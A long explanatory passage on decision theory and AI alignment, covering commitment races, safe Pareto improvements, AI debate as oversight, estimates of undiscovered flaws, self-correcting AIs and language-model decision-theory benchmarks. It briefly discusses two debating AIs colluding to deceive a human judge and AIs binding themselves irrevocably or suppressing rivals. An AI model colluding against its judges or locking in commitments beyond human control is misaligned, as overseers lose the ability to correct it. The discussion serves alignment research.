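- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The most they could hope for is 100 and 50, so they get about 67 and 33.

If the first AI has committed to the second rule and the second AI to the first, their demands total 117 units. Each regards the other as a bully, and in Kokotajlo's scenario they end up in all-out war. Both rules are respectable, and either would have worked if both AIs had used it.

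Kokotajlo argued that even an AI clever enough to be dangerous might not foresee this, because the pressure to commit early could lead it to bind itself before it was wise enough to know better. People can rarely make unbreakable commitments, but an AI might only need to change its code. He had once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't really been able to commit. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

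People can easily overestimate their solutions to commitment races. In April 2025, a forum member posted *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), which proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within four days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

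The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, published a plan in April 2026 for reducing the damage from conflicts between AI systems. The plan describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something, with a delay before either can check what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. CLR studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. For example, an agent might adopt a surrogate goal, which others can threaten instead of the things it really cares about. If the agent gives in to these threats exactly as often as it gave in to threats before, nobody loses bargaining power, but threats that are carried out do less harm.

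When a commenter asked why powerful AI systems would not work this out themselves, CLR agreed that they probably would, but was more concerned that their developers might rule out the solution by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have allowed for this case with one extra clause. Another commenter expected smart agents using a theory like UDT to handle threats without any special arrangements, by following a policy that makes threatening them irrational. CLR replied that the other side may have committed to its threat earlier, when it expected the agents to follow a different policy.

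Commitment races are a good candidate for the example Christiano asked for, since human control is of little use once an AI has bound itself irrevocably. However, they don't show that builders need a finished decision theory. A simple instruction to consult people before making any irrevocable commitment might prevent many of the worst mistakes, although it could also make the AI lose a race. To give that instruction, builders only have to know that the problem exists. CLR's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals* estimates that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff are working on the group's proposed remedy.

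### Debate between AI systems

In May 2025, Dai had a similar argument with researchers who were planning how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposed training an AI by having it argue against another AI. One debater breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A person, or a model imitating one, has to judge only a small part of the dispute. The researchers wanted to use the trained system for AI research inside a company, where a few mistakes would do little harm and staff could keep retraining it. They did not think existing techniques could support a strong argument for its safety.

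The method assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. Dai commented on the version the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) posted on the forum. He worried that the debaters would raise questions unlike any the judges had considered. He said people deal with such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for a machine to learn.

Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's coauthors, broadly shared the concern. He suggested that researchers could rely less on human judgment by formalizing part of a subject and having people check the formal version on familiar cases. Dai still had his 2013 doubts about promising formal theories. He again cited decision theory and Solomonoff induction, and said he knew of no such formalization that had held up over time.

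Irving thought that both of Dai's examples had held up over time in the way Newton's physics has. Newton's theory is wrong, but engineers can rely on it for ordinary speeds and sizes, and physicists noticed where it failed long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Similarly, people already know of games in which the older decision theories go wrong. A debater could point out that a question falls outside the range where a theory is trustworthy, and the system could then decline to answer. People would miss out on some of what the AI knows, but they might still get by.

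Dai replied that people can see that these theories are wrong on some questions but can't say exactly where they are right. Physicists, by contrast, can state the energies and distances at which they have tested Newton's laws. Limiting the decision theories to cases without copies or accurate predictors would exclude many of the situations in which builders most need advice, because AI systems can be copied and their code can be read. Irving admitted that his plan depends on the world being forgiving. If several AI systems are competing and only one with the better theory can win, knowing the limits of the worse theory won't help.

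Another participant rejected the link between decision theory and debate. He said that some questions have a true answer that is hard to find, while others have no true answer and people can only weigh their intuitions and decide what they want. He put decision theory in the second group, along with ethics. Choosing whether to be updateless, for example, means choosing a prior, which he thought called for a kind of moral deliberation. He agreed that people could waste most of the future's value by deliberating badly after building an obedient AI, but he considered that a separate problem from getting debate to work. He also expected questions with hard-to-find true answers to cause trouble in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy.

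His distinction fits counterfactual mugging but not the five-and-ten problem, where nobody defends the agent's choice. Decision theory may also affect how the debaters behave. One commenter feared that the two would do better by cooperating to deceive the judge, and compared their situation to a prisoner's dilemma. The same AI plays both sides during training. If each side treats the other's choice as linked to its own, as forum members wanted copies to do, it has more reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes.

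One of the researchers shared the worry about collusion. A debater that points out a mistake earns a higher reward in that round, so the researchers hoped to show that debaters miss no such rewards after training. They had some ideas for how to show this but did not yet know whether any would work.

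## Whether problems already found show that more remain

When Christiano asked Dai in 2013 for a philosophical problem that AI builders had to solve first, he also wrote, in the comments on *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, that Dai's confidence seemed to rest on intuition and a small number of unrepresentative examples. Dai does infer from a handful of famous ideas, which looked complete but turned out to have faults, that the ideas in an AI's design that hardly anyone has examined probably have faults too. The strength of this inference depends on which other cases should be counted alongside the famous ones, and on whether people have kept finding faults.

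### Which past cases to compare

Dai compared the work of an AI team with past attempts to solve philosophical problems, almost none of which had produced an answer that philosophers accepted as final. He asked readers to suggest other reference classes (sets of past cases used to predict a new one). He also quoted Muehlhauser's advice to use several classes and give more weight to the relevant ones.

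The main objection was that people stop calling a problem philosophical once they have solved it. One commenter added that Galileo, Descartes and Newton thought of their work as philosophy. Another suspected that the sciences of the mind would have emerged even if philosophers had made no progress first.

*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers 2014) reports results from the 2009 survey of philosophers that came up in Dai's dispute with Yudkowsky. Only one answer to the survey's 30 questions had more than 80% support, namely that an external world exists and we can know about it. On 23 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60%. For Newcomb's problem, 31% favored taking two boxes and 21% favored taking one, while 47% gave some other response, such as that they didn't know the problem well enough.

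Chalmers proposed a fairer test, which was to measure how far philosophers have come to agree on the big questions of earlier centuries. Nobody ran the old surveys this would need, so he compared two old lists of problems instead. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 problems for mathematicians, who by 2014 had clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and by 2014 philosophers had reached universal agreement on none of its problems and had come close on almost none.

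Russell wrote long after physics had separated from philosophy, so that separation can't explain the difference. Chalmers accepted that the later separations of fields such as psychology and linguistics explain part of it. But psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body, which was one of the biggest questions in philosophy before psychology became a separate field.

The survey supports Dai's view that an AI team couldn't simply adopt the experts' answers, because on most questions the experts don't agree. *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a paper from January 2026, notes that people have also long doubted whether anyone should settle a philosophical question by relying on experts at all. The paper adds that some philosophers now deny that such questions have true answers. If they are right about metaethics, say, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI's metaethics to be wrong.

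None of this shows that unnoticed problems exist. A team that reads the survey will learn that metaethics is unsettled, so metaethics will not be a hidden problem for them. Chalmers makes another observation that bears more directly on Dai's inference. Philosophers do converge on negative conclusions, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Edmund Gettier described people who have good reasons for a true belief but are right only by luck, and most philosophers accepted his counterexamples. They rarely agree on a positive theory, because almost every argument for one includes a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. Philosophers are therefore better at refuting attractive theories than at establishing correct ones. If an AI team's theories are like those of philosophers, determined critics will probably find faults in many of them.

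A narrower reference class consists of theories that state exactly how an ideal agent should reason or choose. Suppose it contains expected utility maximization with Bayesian updating, the universal prior, timeless decision theory (TDT) and the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT). If Dai is right about the disputed cases, all four had faults. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for predicting from a short record, gives the chance that the next theory is faulty:

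(faulty theories + 1) / (all theories + 2) = 5/6, or about 83%

The rule assumes that the next theory resembles the ones on record. This record is also biased, because Dai and others cited these theories as examples of flawed ideas. Alan Turing's 1936 account of what a step-by-step procedure can compute and Shannon's account of perfect play in chess have both held up. Adding these two lowers the estimate to 5/8, or about 63%. With 20 successes and the same four failures, it would be 19%.

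The choice of examples matters less if a design depends on several new theories. With four failures and two successes on record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 92% chance that at least one of the next three theories is faulty. With four failures and 20 successes, the chance is still 46%.

### Estimating the number of unseen problems

Nobody can tell from a single list of known faults how many others remain, but two lists can help if the people who made them worked separately.

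Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably covered most of the population, but if few do, most of the animals probably escaped both times. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes how software engineers apply the same method to faults in a program. Two inspectors search the code separately, and a fault that both of them find counts as recaptured. The engineers use the resulting estimate of remaining faults to decide whether another inspection is worthwhile. It often is, since inspections find only 57% of faults on average, according to a review cited in the paper.

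Suppose that the first inspector finds n₁ faults and the second finds n₂, and that m faults appear on both lists. The second inspector found m of the first inspector's n₁ faults, a success rate of m/n₁. If she had the same success rate on all the faults in the program, then n₂ is the total multiplied by m/n₁. Rearranging gives:

total ≈ n₁n₂/m

To see how this might work for a decision theory, take some invented figures. One searcher finds 10 problems and another finds 8.

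| Problems on both lists | Estimated total | Different problems found | Estimated number unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 16 | 24 |

With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the searchers had found three problems in common instead of two, the estimated number of unseen problems would fall from 24 to about 12. El-Emam and Laitenberger used simulations to test several versions of the method and found that one by Chapman, which corrects for bias in small samples, worked best for two inspectors. With an overlap of two, it gives an estimate of 16 unseen problems.

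The simple formula also assumes that faults are equally easy to find. If some are much harder to find than others, both inspectors will tend to find the easy ones, so their lists will overlap a lot and the estimate will be too low.

The estimate will also be too low if an item on one list is especially likely to appear on the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* gives the example of hospital doctors who record a case of an infectious disease for one database and are often responsible for reporting it to others too. If an item on one list is less likely to appear on the other, the estimate will be too high. The review recommends using at least three sources, because two are not enough to check for this kind of dependence.

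Software inspections violate some of these assumptions. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam concluded that the method therefore underestimates how many faults remain. They improved the estimate by correcting it based on experience.

### Why the estimate fails for forum members

Several people had ideas resembling TDT and UDT before LessWrong existed. Timelines Wiki lists a 2002 mailing-list message by Hal Finney that Dai later considered close to some of the ideas behind TDT. In March 2006 Dai wrote a mailing-list message that he later called a "proto-UDT". In 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote about a decision procedure devised by Joshua Von Korff. Like TDT, it takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem, where the same condition causes both smoking and cancer but smoking itself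 is harmless.

In *Good and Real* (May 2006), Gary Drescher argued that an agent facing one version of Newcomb's problem should give up $1,000 even when the large box is empty. He later compared this with Nesov's counterfactual mugging. In both cases, the agent gives up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that it would have received if a random event had turned out differently. Drescher thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly and dramatically.

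This overlap is mainly in the solutions these people favored, but the formula requires separate lists of the problems each of them found. The overlap therefore doesn't establish a large m or show that they had found most of the problems.

They were not working separately either. Dai had built his theory partly from ideas on the forum, and Yudkowsky wrote his summary of TDT in reply to Dai. Drescher credited Dai and others with the problem behind "agent simulates predictor", which he had only simplified. Counting it once for Dai and once for Drescher would treat one discovery as two. Such borrowing makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

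The forum's habits could also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Members had no reason to post a fault that someone else had already posted, so the archive probably leaves out many independent rediscoveries. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

The formula also assumes a fixed number of faults, but forum members kept creating new ones. Until Dai wrote UDT down, nobody could have found the fault that he exposed with his two numbered copies. Comparing lists also cannot reveal a problem that everyone on the forum was equally unlikely to notice because they shared interests and training.

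Academic philosophers who didn't use the forum would make a better second group. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) is dated 20 May, about three months before Dai posted his theory. It discusses agents who make a disastrous series of choices under standard decision theory because they can't bind themselves in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that this is no mark against a decision rule if agents who can bind themselves avoid the disaster. Meacham argued that this defense has surprising implications for other debates and that we should reject it.

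Meacham's question was much like the one forum members were asking about counterfactual mugging, so academics and the forum seem to have found one difficulty independently. Forum members found no academic precursor for spurious proofs or agent simulates predictor. Such a small overlap would suggest that many problems remain undiscovered only if both groups had been looking for the same kinds of problems. Meacham wasn't trying to write an agent as a program, so he had little chance of running into problems about proof searches.

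A fairer test would be to give the same written decision rule to three groups that don't communicate and compare the faults they list. The result would apply only to that rule and to the kinds of faults such groups can find.

### Problems and solutions since 2012

Anyone who accepted Dai's inference in 2012 should have expected people to find more problems, while someone who thought forum members had already found nearly all of them should have expected the list to shrink.

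Success on known problems had already proved a poor guide to success on new ones. In August 2009, Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT, if set up correctly, would solve 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature. Less than six months later, Drescher posted his digit-of-pi example, and TDT failed on it.

In 2013 researchers at MIRI described an obstacle for an agent that wants to build its own successor. Suppose the successor will act only after proving that its action is safe. Before switching it on, the agent wants to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can't establish this about its own proofs in general. The agent can therefore approve only a successor with a weaker proof system, which can approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky had already, in 2010,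 named an agent's changes to itself as his first research topic, so this was a new obstacle within a known problem. Demski and colleagues were still working on such questions of trust in 2025.

A more surprising fault turned up in the universal prior, which gives some weight to every program, including short ones that would generate whole universes with intelligent inhabitants. In 2016 Christiano argued that such beings might realize that agents elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could arrange for part of their universe to match an agent's observations exactly until a crucial moment, and then differ in a way that serves their own ends. If specifying this output takes fewer bits than specifying the agent's real observations, the prior will favor the hypothesis that the beings are producing the observations. This problem is separate from the one Dai raised in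 2010, that the prior leaves out worlds no program can generate.

Researchers also solved some problems, at least in part. Slepnev had found no earlier work on programs that each cooperate after proving that the other will, but by 2014 researchers had published a full treatment. In outline, let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so X is true. The programs' proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and both programs cooperate. The same theorem leads the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the $5.

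In 2016, the paper "Logical Induction" treated the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet on it. It showed how to set prices so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This gives a clear meaning to the probability of a statement such as P = NP. In 2009, Dai had not been sure that was possible. Combining the method with UDT then raised a new difficulty, because UDT relies on the agent's earliest and least informed beliefs.

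The pattern fits Dai's forecast better than the prediction of a shrinking list, but his forecast was easy to satisfy because it didn't specify how many problems people would find, or how soon. A quiet period wouldn't have refuted it either, because fewer discoveries could mean that fewer problems remain or that fewer people are looking. The timeline has the word "stagnation?" next to 2012, and Dai later said he had mostly stopped working on decision theory. To tell which explanation is right, someone would need to know how much work went into each discovery.

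### The seven problems of 2023

In 2023 Dai posted a list of seven problems, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of the seven, and most were "wide open". He was no longer sure UDT was on the right track.

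The list might look like evidence that new problems keep appearing, but all seven have some precursor in discussions from 2009 or 2010:

| Problem on Dai's 2023 list | Earlier form |
|---|---|
| People care about themselves in particular, but such values aren't reflectively consistent | Members who cared only about their own world in counterfactual mugging |
| Agents may race to commit before they have finished thinking | Yudkowsky's open question about who acts first in a negotiation |
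| UDT treats views on anthropic reasoning as preferences, without explaining where the preferences come from | Yudkowsky's green rooms |
| A few CDT agents can do better than the TDT or UDT agents around them | A three-player game in the comments on Yudkowsky's summary of TDT |
| Games between agents are more confusing under UDT | Dai's failure to extend UDT1.1 to agents with different goals |
| UDT assumes that agents can read their own code, but people can't | Drescher's question about agents that are only roughly similar |
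| Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what would follow if a program returned something else | The unexplained components in both TDT and UDT |

The list is therefore better evidence that the known problems are hard than that many others remain undiscovered. It still supports a weaker version of Dai's point. Before 2009, someone who knew only the standard dispute over Newcomb's problem could have missed most of these difficulties.

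The first problem concerns indexical values. An agent that knows it will be copied may want both copies to do well, but once the copies exist, each may want a reward for itself. The original agent would therefore prefer to change what its copies will care about. UDT avoids the conflict because its utility function scores whole histories of the world, with no label for which copy is "me", but this doesn't help a person who cares which copy she is.

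In the three-player game, two AIs use TDT and a third uses causal decision theory (CDT). Two of the three play a prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it has. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. A TDT agent is equally likely to face the other TDT agent, which will choose as it does, or the CDT agent, which will defect. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 on average and defecting is worth 1, so the TDT agent cooperates. The CDT agent defects and gets 6. It would get only 5 if it switched to TDT, so it has no reason to switch.

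Yudkowsky replied in 2009 that TDT agents respond to how another agent decides as well as to what it does, so the game falls outside the class of problems he had designed the theory for. He also wondered whether the TDT agents could threaten to defect unless the third agent used TDT. This raised the question of who acts first, and he called his understanding of this "still shaky".

In the comments on the 2023 list, Kosoy argued that some of these puzzles show a limit on every theory. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and one must give way. Any sensible agent will give way if the other car is driven by a rock, which never will. Two agents using the same ideal theory would have to share the advantage, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who gives way. The rock does better than either of them, but that is no reason to decide like a rock. Dai answered that a rock doesn't have a decision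 theory, whereas he was worried about an agent that has one and has a good reason not to adopt UDT.

Kosoy also thought that the seven problems reduced to two unfinished tasks in her research on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that prepare for the worst across a range of possible environments. One task is to explain a principle that seems to follow from part of the theory. Anyone who accepts the principle might also have to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter, and that only the best-off of several copies counts. Kosoy disliked this conclusion and was looking for ways to avoid it. Nobody could have raised this difficulty in 2012, because the theory didn't exist yet.

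The other piece concerns bargaining. Kosoy's agents start by demanding the best payoff they could get, then gradually lower their demands until some group can guarantee what its members demand. She at first wrote that the agents always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. When Dai asked for details, Kosoy realized this was wrong. Three identical agents would all cooperate in the three-player game, but three that lowered their demands at very different speeds might all defect.

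She still thought that research since 2012 had strengthened the case for the intuition behind UDT, but not for any early attempt to formalize it. Dai said that in his experience, new problems tend to appear just when a philosophical solution looks close. He admitted that his skepticism about new ideas had once failed him badly, when Satoshi Nakamoto wrote to him about Bitcoin and he paid little attention. The same skepticism would have been a reason to doubt cooperation by proof and logical induction when they were new, yet the main theorems of both still hold.

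## Whether an AI could find and repair such flaws itself

A very capable AI might find and correct faults in its own decision rule and starting beliefs, though it would have to look for them using the same rule and beliefs that contain the faults. If it succeeded, people may not have to find every problem themselves, and a hidden problem would do harm only until the AI corrected it.

### An agent that can never doubt its prior

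In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai gave an example of a mind that could be highly intelligent and still be unable to do philosophy. It maximizes expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule, and starts from the universal prior, which covers only worlds that a program could generate and so gives zero probability to one with a halting oracle (a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop). Bayes' rule says that the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

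P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

When P(H) is zero, the posterior probability is zero whatever the evidence, so an agent that rules out halting oracles will never come to believe that a box is one, however long it watches the box. A person might instead give the box one chance in a trillion of being a halting oracle and otherwise assume that it is guessing. Each correct answer then doubles the odds in favor of the oracle. After 40 correct answers the odds are about even, and after 60 they are about a million to one.

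One commenter argued that the agent could come to believe in the oracle after all. A human brain runs a computable process, and a person can become convinced that the box is an oracle. The prior therefore covers a program that thinks the way the person does, and the agent will give that program more weight as the box keeps answering correctly. Another member replied that running a program is different from believing its conclusions. The agent would correctly predict that the person will call the box an oracle, but would think the person mistaken. The agent and the person would place the same bets on the box's next answer, but they could disagree about any decision that depends on what the box is.

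A further objection was that nobody could tell a true oracle from a good impostor. An impostor could classify a program as stopping if there is a proof of this shorter than some astronomically large limit, and as running forever otherwise. A program could do that in principle, so the agent gives such a device some prior probability. Someone answered with a test that uses a program which searches all proofs up to the limit for a proof that it will itself stop. If it finds one, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. If the proof system is sound, there is no such proof, so the program stops. A true oracle will classify it as stopping, but the impostor will classify it as running forever.

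A reader complained that this program could not finish within the lifetime of the universe, but it doesn't need to finish, because a person can work out the right answer from the argument and then ask the box. The test does require guessing which proof system the impostor uses. Each time the box passed a test, Dai's agent would conclude that it was facing a better impostor.

Others asked in what sense the agent was wrong. One wrote that if it loses money on bets about uncomputable sequences, perhaps making money isn't its goal. Another wanted a reason, beyond intuition, to trust the person over the agent. Dai found it intuitively obvious that a mind unable to see the error was defective, but also asked how anyone could check that intuition.

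The agent is an idealization, since no computer can calculate the universal prior. Whether real AI systems would get stuck in a similar way depends partly on why people don't get stuck. Dai offered three explanations. Nearly all possible minds might be able to do philosophy, with utility maximizers as a rare exception. Evolution might have produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or people might just have been lucky. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect an AI to have the ability by default.

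A commenter who returned to the post eight years later leaned toward the first. He thought people do philosophy because they look for simple approximations to everything, including their own decisions. A creature that made decisions differently could have the same skill but come up with different ideas. If he is right, an AI might be good at philosophy and still settle on a decision rule that people would reject.

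### What a CDT agent turns itself into

An agent that can rewrite its own code can replace its original decision rule. Causal decision theory (CDT) even gives it a reason to do so, but that reason applies only to some predictions.

Suppose an AI running CDT chooses a new program for itself on June 1. On June 3 it will face Newcomb's problem with each of two predictors, who are both right 99% of the time. The early predictor copied the AI's code on May 31 and has already either filled its opaque box or left it empty. The late predictor will inspect the new program on June 2. The AI's choice on June 1 can affect only the late prediction, so it will choose a program that takes only the opaque box from the late predictor and both boxes from the early one.

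The early predictor can work out from the old code what the AI will turn into. The average winnings are therefore:

| Program on June 3 | Early predictor | Late predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| The successor that CDT selects | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A program that takes one box from both | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

This successor, the "son of CDT", has no reason to rewrite itself again, so it passes Yudkowsky's test of reflective consistency. It still collects far less from the early predictor than it might have, though a causal theorist will say that it lost nothing there. The AI has therefore fixed everything that CDT counts as a fault, and the theories disagree about whether the smaller payoff is one.

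The same cutoff applies to copies. In the prisoner's dilemma, the successor will cooperate with a twin whose choice depends causally on the successor's commitment, but it will defect against a twin too far away for any signal to reach.

In a 2018 discussion on Facebook, the AI researcher Michael Cohen argued that such flaws mattered little. He was more than 99% confident that building a superintelligent AI that ran CDT and had the right goals would turn out well. He knew that it would not run CDT for long, but he trusted whatever it turned itself into. He wanted researchers to move from decision theory to other problems, such as how an AI can tell what its goals refer to in its own model of the world.

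Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player uses logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, and predictably rejects any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent making the proposal gets one cent if it offers $9.99 and nothing if it offers less, so it offers $9.99.

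Cohen asked why the CDT agent could not foresee this and, before any such opponent existed, turn itself into something that nobody could exploit. Yudkowsky replied that the CDT agent would see no way to do so. It would expect the LDT agent to work out what successor it was going to build, and to reject offers below $9.99 from that successor too. Since the CDT agent would regard these rejections as beyond its control, it would build a successor that also settles for one cent.

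Cohen doubted that the LDT agent could define which programs to exploit. If it treated any type of program fairly, the CDT agent would build that type. If it exploited every agent created after the first CDT agent, it would have to exploit almost everyone, since some human has surely used CDT already. Yudkowsky thought "son of CDT" was one particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build and that an opponent could recognize. A forum member later pointed out that the successor could try to hide its origins.

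Yudkowsky's example assumes that the LDT agent can hold out for $9.99. If both agents could commit this way, each might demand nearly everything and both would get nothing, as in a commitment race. The example still shows that self-modification does not always remove a weakness, because CDT gives the agent no reason to try the remedy.

Cohen also argued, without relying on bargaining, that the first superintelligent AI would make sure nobody built a serious rival. Even if the AI were less powerful, he would count the outcome as a success only if it could do this. This makes his 99% easier to defend on Earth, but much of the difficulty then lies in building an AI that can safely suppress all its rivals. The argument also doesn't cover agents that the AI can never reach.

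### Letting an AI do the philosophy

People who reject CDT noticed that its advice seemed odd and asked whether the theory was right. They did not use CDT to reach their conclusion. An AI might question its own decision rule in the same way if it could reason about the rule without relying on it to judge the answer.

Yudkowsky explained in a 2012 comment why he didn't want to depend on an AI to find and repair such flaws. He thought an AI might in principle answer a philosophical question that its builders couldn't, but he considered it very unreliable for them to claim that a certain computation would give the right answer when they had no idea how to find it themselves. In his view, philosophical questions are hard because "we don't know what procedure will output the right answer", not because they take too much calculation. Anyone who had the procedure could probably get the answer with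 little computing power. To illustrate this, he asked readers to imagine someone announcing a program that needed a thousand years of processor time to solve free will.

Dai took nearly the opposite position in 2019. He did not expect human researchers to settle decision theory so definitively that an AI would never need to correct it. One commenter saw a difficulty with relying on the AI, since a method guaranteed to find the right decision theory would itself amount to a solution of decision theory. The commenter also asked why builders should trust an AI to remove its flaws if they can't verify that it is free of them.

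On the first point, Dai compared the task to factoring a large number, where it is better to look for a factoring algorithm than to start trying divisors by hand. On the second, he asked how anyone could verify that a decision theory has no flaws when nobody has a formal definition of a flaw. Researchers could write a definition, but it might be flawed too. They could also search for flaws indefinitely and still not know whether they had missed any.

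The same worry applies to whatever method the AI uses to do philosophy. Dai guessed that this method has a larger basin of attraction than decision theory does, meaning that an AI could start further from the right method and still correct its way toward it. As evidence, he pointed out that people don't seem to have started anywhere near a correct decision theory, but plausibly have a way of doing philosophy that can improve itself. If he is right, getting the method slightly wrong would be less dangerous than getting the decision theory slightly wrong.

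Yudkowsky and Dai agreed that builders need to understand the procedure the AI will use, but they differed over whether it can be general. Yudkowsky's free will example suggests that finding the procedure for a question is most of the work of answering it. Dai hoped for one procedure that would handle many questions nobody has answered yet, as a factoring algorithm handles numbers nobody has factored. The numbered copies example gives his hope some support, because he recognized the failure there without having a definition of failure, and other members agreed with him at once. Philosophers' poor record of agreeing on positive theories is evidence against it, since a method with a large basin of attraction should lead people to agree more often.

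Another reader feared the philosophy an AI might produce. He imagined an AI announcing a new decision theory that would take 25 billion years to explain but required it to kill him. He also thought the plan was circular, because making an AI safe enough to solve decision theory would require having already solved it. Dai knew of no realistic way to avoid leaving some of the work to AI. He wished the world would stop building such systems until people had studied every aspect of their safety, but he didn't think it would.

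About fifteen years after the Singularity Institute began working on decision theory, a forum member asked why it had not left that work to the AI. The institute had expected an early AI to replace most of its own components as it improved, and the member wanted to know why such an AI would not also notice that its decision theory made it exploitable and replace that too.

One member, who thought decision theories were more like values than factual beliefs, answered that agents starting from CDT and from evidential decision theory (EDT) would end up rewriting themselves into different programs, however intelligent they were. Another thought that greater intelligence would almost certainly make agents cooperate with their copies. He granted that not all agents would agree, and compared them to Bayesians, who converge on the same beliefs only if their priors are compatible and never come to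 believe anything to which they gave a probability of zero. He guessed that almost all real minds would fall into one class, but said that nobody had studied this.

The member who had compared decision theories to values also suggested that, as a safeguard, an AI could avoid actions that rely on a decision theory people might reject after more thought, and meanwhile help them think it through. This applies the idea of keeping people in control to the choice of decision theory.

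Dai also replied, saying that the AI would ideally solve decision theory by doing good philosophy, and that it would be dangerous for it to spend superhuman amounts of computation on anything else before looking for flaws. But he considered bad philosophy a serious risk. He feared subtler mistakes than choosing CDT or "son of CDT", which did not worry him much. For example, an AI might spend too long simulating another agent, which would give that agent an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favor.

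### What language models know and what they prefer

The AI systems of 2026 are very different from Dai's agent with its fixed prior. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including philosophy papers and forum arguments about decision theory. Researchers can ask them about decision theory problems.

In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and several co-authors released DTBench, a benchmark about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. The 407 competence questions, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case, have objectively correct answers. The other 130 are about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would take one box or two.

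In the 2024 study, models that scored higher on the competence questions also gave more answers favoring EDT over CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports the same pattern among recent Claude models. Both competence and agreement with EDT rose when Anthropic let a model compute for longer before answering.

This could be because weak models lean toward EDT as much as strong ones but often can't work out what it recommends. The benchmark's developers tested this by grouping questions about the same scenario. After they accounted for how well each model understood a scenario, its general competence still predicted which side it took, so better comprehension of each case is not the whole explanation.

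The developers found a correlation of 0.97 between competence and opposition to CDT among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's, and 0.80 across all companies (a correlation of 1 would put all the models on a straight line). But the release dates of Anthropic's leading models predicted their attitudes just as well as competence did, so something else that changed in Anthropic's training over the same period could be responsible. Forum members suggested that Anthropic had trained its models on more text from LessWrong, or text influenced by it, and that other companies had trained theirs on Claude's output. If so, the models may have absorbed the forum's conclusions without working them out.

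EDT may also be the wrong name for what the models prefer, since EDT and FDT give the same answer to nearly all of the benchmark's questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it followed FDT in 10. These counts depend on the model's own judgment of what FDT recommends, because nobody had labeled the questions with FDT's answers.

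An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this description less well. The developers examined 17 questions on which it did not fully side with EDT. They judged that EDT and FDT imply the same answer on 13 of these, so the model departed from both theories on most of them.

One of the 12 cases in which Mythos 5 saw a conflict shows that it can reason well but that the result is hard to interpret. A company may face a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends it a letter demanding $100 million if either there is a scandal or the company will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Under EDT, a company that gets the letter should pay. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, but if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million.

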